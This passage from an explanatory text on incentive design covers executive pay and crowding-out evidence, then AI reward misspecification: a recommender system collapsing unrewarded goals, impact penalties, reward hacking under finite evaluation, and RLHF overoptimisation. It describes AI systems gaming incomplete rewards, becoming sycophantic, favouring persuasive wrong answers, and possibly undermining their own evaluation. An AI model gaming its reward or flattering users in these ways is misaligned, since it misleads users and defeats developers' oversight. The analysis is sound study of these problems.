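The biased executive is the worse choice on a flat wage. But when the company sets the best reward for each executive, the biased one produces 80% more gain than the unbiased one (0.025 against 0.014), because the company can make the reward nearly twice as strong without leading the executive to neglect impact.

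### How much the bias is worth

The example exaggerates the benefit, because a company can usually pay something for impact too. In the full model it pays b₁ for measured profit and b₂ for measured impact, and the average allocation is α + (b₁ − b₂)/c. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between each measure and the true result. If all the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the best executive has

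α = a* − (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3c + k).

With a* = 0.5, c = k = 1, ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.4. The best rewards for an unbiased executive are 0.38 for profit and 0.32 for impact. For the biased executive they are 0.40 and 0.30, so the bias lets the company pay more for profit and less for impact.

However, hiring the biased executive adds only about 1% to what the company gains from using incentives. Even if the impact measure contained no information (ρ₂ = 0), the bias would add only an eighth. The company would still pay a little for measured impact, just to offset the effect of the profit reward, and this reduces the benefit of the executive's bias.

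### When an unbiased executive is better

If the executive knows nothing that the company doesn't, the company can hire someone who agrees with it and pay a flat wage. It should do the same if neither measure gives any information about true results, since a reward would then only make the executive respond to noise. If both measures are perfect, it can pay the same rate for each, and the two rewards cancel out on average.

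*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026), which presents a later version of the model, shows that an unbiased executive is best whenever the company measures both goals equally well, even if it measures both badly. Bias can be useful only when the company measures one goal better than the other.

An unbiased executive is also best if one of the measures, such as a log of hours, records exactly how much of the resource went to a goal. In the numerical example, the company could pay for hours spent on impact at a rate that cancels the average pull of the profit reward. The executive would still shift towards profit in good years and away from it in bad ones.

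The basic model assumes that the company can see what a candidate would choose. If the company hires someone it believes would choose 0.3 but who would actually choose 0.1, the average allocation is 0.3 instead of 0.5. Candidates can reveal their preferences through acts that require a sacrifice, such as donating to charity or, at the other extreme, closing plants at a previous company. Chaigneau and colleagues show that companies can infer preferences correctly if pretending requires a large enough sacrifice, although candidates may exaggerate or play down their views.

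### Shared missions and biased specialists

The more familiar advice is to hire people who share the organisation's mission. In a 2005 model by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, workers care about different missions and tend to join organisations that share theirs. A religious school that hires religious teachers, for example, needs less money to motivate them. As Chaigneau and colleagues point out, models of this kind usually have one activity, effort, which always benefits the employer. But an executive who divides a fixed budget between profit and impact can do too much for impact, because every unit spent on it comes out of profit.

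Canice Prendergast made an earlier case for employing biased people, in papers from 2007 and 2008. The 2007 paper deals with officials who have no financial incentives. In immigration enforcement, where the public and the applicants want different things, he argues for hiring officials biased against the applicants, because they will work harder at finding violations. In the 2008 paper, workers are also paid on a single overall measure, and the employer divides the work among specialists who each care especially about their own task.

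Prendergast's solution works only if an employer can separate the tasks. A hospital can hire one person to treat patients and another to run prevention programmes, but Chaigneau and Sahuguet's argument still applies to whoever has to divide the budget between them.

The theories also differ on pay. In Prendergast's 2008 model, more biased agents receive weaker incentives because their motivation takes the place of money. In a 2016 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people who care more about impact choose contracts with weaker profit incentives, because strong ones would draw them away from the work they value. Chaigneau and Sahuguet instead predict that a given company will offer stronger profit incentives to people who care more about impact.

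That prediction can reverse when many companies compete for executives. Companies with the worst measures of impact hire the executives who care most about it, and they may use weak incentives for both profit and impact, because paying strongly for one goal is safer when the other is measured well. If companies differ a lot in how well they measure impact and executives differ only a little in their preferences, the most impact-minded executives will have the weakest profit incentives. In either case, executives who care more about impact should receive less pay for measured impact, and the gap between their profit and impact incentives should be wider.

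### Pay for environmental and social goals

*Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) reports that 75% of S&P 500 companies include environmental, social or governance goals in executive pay. According to ProMarket, these goals range from lower carbon emissions to a more diverse workforce. This seems at first to count against the theory, which favours relying on the executive's own preferences where measurement is poor.

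But the rewards for these wider goals seem to be small. The two 2026 papers cite a study by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, which found that the vast majority of executive incentives depended on the share price. They also cite a study by David Walker, who called the weak environmental and social incentives "window dressing". This fits the model, which predicts a small positive reward for impact alongside a large one for profit.

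It fits other explanations just as well. In the two-task model of factory work, an employer also pays little for what it can't measure, whatever the worker's preferences. And a company that cares only about profit might add a small environmental bonus for appearances. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the executives want and compare their contracts. Chaigneau and colleagues suggest using donations, affiliations and voting records as evidence of those preferences.

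Hospitals may offer a clearer test of the theory. Chaigneau and colleagues cite two studies. Amanda Goodall found higher quality in hospitals run by doctors, and Jenkins, Short and Ho found that the pay of non-profit hospital CEOs increasingly follows profit and size instead of quality. The theory can explain both findings if doctors care more about patients than other managers do. It also predicts, more specifically, that the gap between financial and quality incentives should be wider for CEOs who are doctors. Neither finding settles this, because that would require comparing the contracts of CEOs who are doctors with those of CEOs who are not.

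### Whether pay weakens the executive's own preferences

All of these arguments assume that the executive's preferences are fixed. But a reward for profit could make an executive care less about impact, an effect economists call crowding out. The company would then lose the concern for impact that it hired the executive for and that was meant to balance the reward.

The best-known evidence comes from two papers that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. *A Fine Is a Price* studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt an obligation to the staff, and came to treat lateness as a service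 they could buy.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, students received a fixed sum for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who received nothing more got about 28 right. A payment of 0.1 shekels per correct answer reduced this to 23, while 1 shekel raised it to 35 and 3 shekels to 34. In another experiment, school pupils collected donations for charity. Unpaid pupils collected an average of 239 shekels, pupils on a 1% commission collected 154, and pupils on 10% collected 219. The researchers paid the commission, so it took nothing from the charity.

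These results contradict the one-task model, in which any increase in b raises effort. A simple fix is to assume that the first payment removes some of the effort people would have supplied for free, and that each further increase raises effort as usual. Pay then has to be large enough to make up for the initial loss.

Bénabou and Tirole have offered two explanations for why paying people to do something might weaken their own motivation to do it. In a 2003 paper, they describe a principal who knows something the agent doesn't, and an agent who draws conclusions from the offer. A child promised money for eating a vegetable may infer that it tastes bad. The reward can work while it lasts but leave the agent less willing afterwards. In a 2006 paper, they propose that people do good deeds partly to show others, or themselves, what they care about. A payment makes the deed look less generous,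 so it removes part of the reason for doing it.

A Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) fits the second explanation. They invited people to take a health examination to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed for about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Payment had no significant effect on men.

Rewards for actual blood donation seem to work better. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Gifts attracted more donors, and more valuable gifts attracted even more, although many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive. The teacher bonuses in India showed that small rewards don't always backfire at work either. Crowding out therefore seems real but far from universal, and it seems most likely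 when a small payment is introduced into a relationship that previously depended on goodwill.

Executives are already paid a lot, so another share grant is unlikely to change the nature of the job the way a fine changed the day-care centres. But the experiments mostly test whether paying for an activity weakens the motivation for that same activity, while the danger for the executive is that years of being paid for profit weaken an interest in something else. If a reward with b/c = 0.2 also moved the executive's own choice from 0.3 to 0.4, the average allocation would be 0.6. A company that wanted 0.5 would then have to start with someone even more biased, at about 0.2.

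## A recommender system rewarded for two of four goals

Teachers, factory workers and executives put some effort into work their pay doesn't reward, often because they care about it. Software that ranks posts on a social media platform may have no reason to pursue anything outside its reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose only goal is an incomplete reward, which it never stops pursuing.

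In the example, a platform has four goals: ad revenue, the quality of user engagement (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward the system only for ad revenue and engagement quality.

### The model

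Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term "attributes" for the things the principal cares about. They represent a state of the world as a list of attribute levels, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and its value to the principal, U(s), rises with every attribute. The system's reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

The attributes share limited resources, such as users' attention and screen space. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b_i.

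In incremental optimisation, the system starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, always through feasible states, until the reward approaches the highest level it can reach. The system incurs no penalty for effort, so the strength of its incentive is the amount of optimisation, meaning how far it has moved along its path.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the platform's value as the sum of the four attributes, and require their squares to add up to no more than 100. In their example, the platform starts with a chronological or random feed, which has high diversity and well-being. To illustrate, suppose ad revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and every floor is zero. Suppose also that the system raises the two rewarded attributes together and lowers the other two together.

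| Each rewarded attribute | Each unrewarded attribute | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system gains seven units of the rewarded attributes for each unit it gives up of the other two. When all four attributes are at 5, it gains one unit for each unit it gives up, and after that it gives up more than it gains. In the last step, the reward rises by 1% while the total value falls by 12%. Someone tracking only the reward would see steady improvement.

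The outcome also depends on how many attributes the reward covers. If the system gives equal weight to every attribute it is rewarded for, the total ends at 10 when the reward covers one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. The platform's total is 16 without the system, so using the system is better only if the reward covers at least three attributes.

### Why the unrewarded attributes collapse

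Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 concerns where the system ends up. If its path settles at a state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unrewarded attribute k.

Diversity settles at its floor. If it were any higher, the system could increase its reward by lowering diversity slightly and using the freed resources to raise ad revenue.

This doesn't make the final state bad, because the rewarded attributes may have gained more than the others lost. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome can be as bad as one likes. It looks at the feasible states worth at least some amount u,

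{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

and requires this set to be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. This happens, for instance, when further gains in each attribute bring less and less value for the resources they use.

The theorem states that this condition holds exactly when incomplete rewards are dangerous in the following sense. Choose any u, any reward that leaves something out, and any attribute k that it leaves out. If the floor bₖ is low enough, optimisation eventually brings the principal's value down to u or less. The argument has three steps:

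1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, find the one with the highest reward. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. From that state, lower attribute k a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The reward is now higher than in any state worth at least u.
3. A system that keeps pushing the reward towards its maximum eventually passes that level, so it must then be in a state worth less than u.

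The platform example can't show an unlimited loss because its constraint makes sense only for levels above zero. A negative level has a positive square, so it would use up resources instead of freeing them. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a more suitable example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the reward covers only happiness.

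With floors of zero, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25. If the floor for beauty were −100 instead, the system would lower beauty by 100 units to raise happiness by 0.07, ending with happiness at 4.32 and a total of about −96.

### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on every attribute competing for resources. This assumption doesn't seem to hold for the Indian teacher bonuses. If good reading lessons also help with science, a school can't save effort by making science results worse.

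Theorem 2 also depends on how far the unrewarded attributes can fall. In Neth's example with floors of zero, a world that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 gets worse, with the total falling from 6 to 4.25. A world that starts with both at 2 gets slightly better. Likewise, the recommender system harms the platform only if the total started above 14.1.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although an incomplete reward can clearly do harm even when such a limit exists. Neth suggests requiring instead that some unrewarded attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that full optimisation makes things worse.

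This condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The platform doesn't meet it at a total of 16, since the platform could reach 17.3 with no diversity, but the system still leaves the platform worse off. The condition is still easier to apply than compactness, because it only requires checking whether losing something the reward ignores would be worse than the status quo.

The decline also requires the system to keep optimising. If it stopped when all four attributes were at 5, the platform would have the best possible outcome even with the same incomplete reward. Both theorems describe what happens in the end, not how soon the decline begins.

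Rewarding all four attributes doesn't remove the problem if the weights are wrong. Suppose the platform gives ad revenue and engagement quality ten times as much weight as the other two. The system then ends with ad revenue and engagement quality at 7.04 each and the others at 0.70 each, for a total of 15.5, which is still worse than no system.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes are bounded, each of these states is the best one under some reward that rises with every attribute. For the platform, one such state has ad revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. Cross and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a reward.

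### Penalising side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the system can't do this kind of harm if it holds the unrewarded attributes constant. If the reward also weights the rewarded attributes as the principal does, every gain in reward is an equal gain for the principal.

In the platform example, this also prevents all of the benefit. Keeping diversity and well-being at 7 each takes 98 of the 100 units of resources, and the system can't improve how the other 2 units are split between ad revenue and engagement quality, so the total stays at 16. If diversity and well-being started at 6 each, however, 26 units would be idle, and the system could use them to raise the total from 14 to 19.5 without lowering any of the four goals.

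A penalty is more flexible than a ban. The system could lose p units of reward for each unit that diversity or well-being falls.

| Penalty (p) | Each rewarded attribute | Each unrewarded attribute | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1/7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 19.0 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 7 | 16 |

Using the system is better than not using it for any penalty between 1/7 and 7, so the designers don't need to choose the exact value. But they need to measure diversity and well-being, and if they could do that, they could reward them directly.

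Researchers have therefore looked for penalties on change in general. The best known is attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020), which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe. The designer chooses a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing, and a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is how well the system could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty for the action is

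Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|,

the total change in what the system could still achieve. The designer divides this by a scale factor, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts it from the reward.

For example, a robot might be rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, with a vase in its way. Knocking the vase over would make every auxiliary goal that involves an intact vase harder to achieve, so the robot would receive a penalty even though nobody specified one for breaking vases. The method assumes that actions with large effects on many auxiliary goals tend to have large effects on what people care about. Overman and Bayati point out that the method requires working out Q_i for each goal, gives no principled way to choose the weight, and doesn't guarantee a limit on harm.

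Large penalties can also lead the system to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026), a method that penalises AI agents for specific bad actions during training, is meant to avoid this. According to its design rules, an agent trained mainly on penalties drifts into inaction, and penalising a lack of progress is a mistake because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.

The right amount of impact also depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, so nobody minds a broken vase. They also imagine that the vase is sacred to those patients, who believe breaking it will slow their recovery. A general rule against changing things would treat both cases the same way.

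### Updating the reward over time

Designers can also change the reward as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base this on what they call sensitivity,

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

which is how much value another unit of resources brings when the system spends it on attribute i. For the platform, this equals 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward the first two for now.

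Updating the reward guarantees nothing if the system can behave in any way that raises its reward. It might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny gain in ad revenue before anyone could react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers unrewarded attributes only as much as it must to raise the rewarded ones. If the reward covers the most sensitive attributes, small enough changes then always benefit the principal. The designers can let the system run for a while, check the sensitivities and set a new reward. On the platform, they would stop when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the system changes the world more slowly than people respond.

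Combining updates with a ban on side effects gives a stronger result. At each step, the designers reward the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the system holds the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state if U is concave and C is convex, meaning roughly that extra attributes bring diminishing value and rising costs. In the platform example, two steps are enough:

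1. Reward ad revenue and diversity. Both move to 5, and the total rises from 16 to 18.
2. Reward engagement quality and well-being. Both move to 5, and the total rises to 20.

Neth mainly objects that the second step requires the designers to measure well-being, when the problem arose because they couldn't. They also need to know how sensitive the platform's value is to each attribute, and the system has to hold constant things that nobody can measure.

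Neth proposes a less demanding strategy of optimising the best available reward, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better reward. The platform would stop just after its total passed 20. The designers wouldn't need to measure the total, but they would need to know whether it was rising or falling. That can be hard to tell if the damage appears late or has other causes. The system also has to allow people to switch it off.

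Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested updating the reward for small language models. The reward came from a second model, trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, retrained the reward model, and trained the language model on it again. A much larger model stood in for the human judges, so the researchers could check the true score at any time.

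Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most versions of the method the gains became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Some language models that had learnt to exploit an early reward never fully recovered, whereas restarting from the original model in each round was more reliable. The updates improved the estimate of one fixed standard, so these results don't show what happens when the judges themselves overlook something important.

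Designers can also give different partial rewards to different copies of a model and combine the results. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) works out when this produces outputs that no single reward could. In its example, the designer wants a reading list with a particular balance of topics but can steer each copy only by broad subject.

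### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI rewards to contracts in economics. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Economists think such contracts are usually impossible to write, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in AI. Designers can't foresee everything either, engineering a fuller reward takes a lot of work, and current methods can't teach some goals. They conclude that incomplete rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

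Following the multitask model, they advise designers to weaken or omit some rewards for things that are easy to measure. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for speed may therefore make it a worse driver overall.

This advice can fail when the system has no motivation besides its rewards. In the multitask model, a builder on a fixed fee still does some good work. But if the platform stopped rewarding engagement quality but still rewarded ad revenue, the system would push engagement quality to zero too, and the total would be 10 instead of 14.1. Leaving out a reward helps only if something else maintains the unrewarded goals, or if the designers also reduce the amount of optimisation.

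Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest widening the reward's coverage. Designers could imitate a franchise contract by rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. For instance, a company might reward a photo-tagging system partly for how many users stay on the network and for avoiding bad publicity. When Google's tagging software labelled Black people as gorillas, the offence probably hurt the company on several such measures.

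However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts work between people mainly because laws and social norms fill the gaps. A person hired to carry boxes walks around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because breaking it could lead to a bill, dismissal or guilt. The researchers expect that AI systems will also need some way to consult such norms.

### An agent that shares some of the principal's goals

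The recommender system ignores everything outside its reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, instead consider an AI agent whose earlier training has given it some concern for all of the principal's goals. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort between N goals, and evaluators score only K of them. Goal i is worth w_i per unit to the principal, and the evaluation gives it a weight of r_i. The agent behaves as if its own weight on the goal were

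- λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluation covers the goal
- (1 − λ)·w_i if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. At λ = 0, the agent pursues what the principal wants, and at λ = 1, it pursues only its score. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

For example, suppose two goals are worth 1 each, and effort e on a goal produces √e. The evaluation covers only the first goal, with r = 1, so the agent's weights are 1 and 1 − λ. The agent shifts effort between the goals until an extra unit would add the same weighted output on either one, which happens when the efforts are in the ratio 1 to (1 − λ)².

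| λ | Effort on the evaluated goal | Effort on the other goal | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

Even modest concern for the unevaluated goal prevents most of the loss. With λ = 0.5, the agent puts four times as much effort into the evaluated goal as into the unevaluated one, but the principal loses only 5% because effort on each goal has diminishing returns.

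Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation omits some goals, the agent puts too little effort into those goals (or at best no more than the right amount, if it gives some goals no effort at all). They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable. But the proof doesn't set a minimum size for the distortion, and a loss of 1% may not matter. Neglecting an unevaluated goal is also milder than reward hacking in the usual sense, since the agent may be pursuing the other goals exactly as the evaluators intended.

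### Predicting which goals will suffer

To predict distortions before anyone uses an agent, Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each goal, equal to the agent's weight on it divided by the principal's:

D_i = (agent's weight on goal i) / w_i.

Developers can often calculate what a reward model responds to, but employers can rarely do the same for human pay. Suppose the people who compare answers have trouble telling pleasant falsehoods from uncomfortable truths. The reward then gives too much weight to pleasing the user, so the index for that goal is high and the index for accuracy is low. An agent trained on this reward is likely to flatter people.

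Effort is limited, so a goal's index matters only in comparison with the others. Wang and Huang claim instead that a covered goal gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. A small change to the example shows that this is wrong. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the evaluated goal has an index of 0.95, so by their claim it should get less than half of the effort. It actually gets 78%, because the index of the other goal is only 0.5.

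### Coverage when agents have more tools

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, such as a web browser or access to a database. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that work together. With T tools, they assume at least

T + α·T(T − 1)/2

goals, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than T², the evaluated fraction K/N approaches zero.

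The last two columns of the table extend the earlier example to many equally valuable goals, assuming that a fifth of the pairs interact and that evaluators can cover two goals per tool.

| Tools | Goals | Covered by the evaluation | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 18% | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 2% | 1% | 32% |
| 10,000 | About 10 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | 7% |

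Coverage falls as Wang and Huang predict. They also claim that the distortion keeps growing, but in this example the loss eventually shrinks, because when the evaluation covers almost nothing, the agent's remaining concern for the principal's goals determines where nearly all the effort goes. The model omits the possibility that, in practice, developers might train the agent harder on the few goals they can score, which would raise λ or r and could make the loss grow again.

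The fall in coverage also depends on assumptions. If each new tool works with only a few others, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluators may be able to keep up. A single overall score can also cover several goals, although Wang and Huang treat it as covering just one. The sum of the platform's four attributes is a single number, and a system that maximised it would reach the best outcome. As in Baker's model of teachers' pay, the score has to respond to each goal in the right proportion.

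The further claim that better coverage and a lower λ each make the other more valuable rests only on an intuition. The paper also labels as conjecture its suggestion that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to check. If they do, making an agent more capable could leave the principal worse off.

Their prediction about tools is easier to test. Researchers could give one model different numbers of tools and measure how well it does on goals that the evaluation doesn't cover.

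## Language models trained against a learned reward

Developers cannot measure how helpful a language model's answer is as directly as a platform can measure its ad revenue. One common solution is to train the language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer is the principal, the language model is the agent, and the predicted preference is the performance measure.

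### Learning a reward from comparisons

Labellers read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and its training adjusts the scores until they predict the labellers' choices as well as possible. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller chooses answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Labellers choose between answers as a Boltzmann-rational agent with a temperature of 1 would, so they pick the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap between the scores is larger.

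A reward learned this way covers whatever affects the labellers' choices, which isn't quite what the developer wants. Labellers can't penalise a mistake they don't notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Labellers may also reward something the developer doesn't want, such as agreement with a user's false belief (sycophancy).

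In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked for this problem in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then generated ordinary replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more replies, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

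A learned reward can score agreement below correction on average even when labellers usually prefer agreement, because the scores also depend on how lopsided the choices are. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is dangerous and loses 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average agreeing reply scores about 0.1 less than the correction.

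### How a penalty sets the strength of the reward

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable on unusual answers. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

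Take two answers that the original model gives equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let p be the new probability of the better one. Raising p slightly adds reward at a rate of 1 and adds to KL at a rate of ln(p/(1 − p)). The best p is where the gain equals the penalty:

β·ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1, or p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β).

The better answer therefore reaches 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. For any number of answers, the rule is

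new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β).

The incentive strength is 1/β, and the reward multiplies the original model's odds. A weak reward can therefore leave much of the original model's preferences in place. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, the original model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral reply at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. If the model is trained on these values at β = 1, it still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time. If the developer exaggerates the rewards to 3 and 0, that share falls to 31%.

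Strengthening the reward is safe only if the reward is accurate. Suppose the original model is right half the time. Correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, except for one answer in a thousand that is wrong but persuasive enough to score 5.

| Penalty weight (β) | Correct answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.9% | 0.7 |
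| 1 | 68% | 7% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 84% | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 5.0 |

A developer who tested this reward on the original model's answers would find it almost perfect, because correct answers score 1 and wrong ones average 0.01. But training makes the persuasive errors common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the reward looks predictive before training, but training lowers the rate of acceptable answers.

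### The first measurements of overoptimisation

In the table, correct answers first become more common and then almost disappear, while the average reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern carefully for language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller models and checked the results against the gold reward.

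They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n moves the output away from the original model by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

In the example with persuasive errors, the highest-scoring answer is correct 99% of the time in a sample of 10 but only 37% of the time in a sample of 1,000, because the larger sample usually contains a persuasive error.

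Let d be the square root of KL. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − γ·ln d).

The constants α and γ differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

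Suppose α = 1 and γ = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and to 0.66 with 60,000. It would not reach zero until about 24 million answers, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

Larger reward models had a smaller γ, so the language model could gain more before the decline began. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

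In these experiments, the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

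Random error in the reward can't explain the decline on its own. Suppose the score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The true reward then keeps rising, on average half as fast as the score. For the true reward to fall, the score must have a more systematic error. For instance, if longer answers were better among those the labellers saw, the reward model may also favour answers that are far too long.

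Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado, which the smaller reward model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, not the gap between labellers' choices and what people really want.

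### Later evidence on the curves

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and found that the curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline.

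*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern when the reward came from rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). In one medical experiment, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

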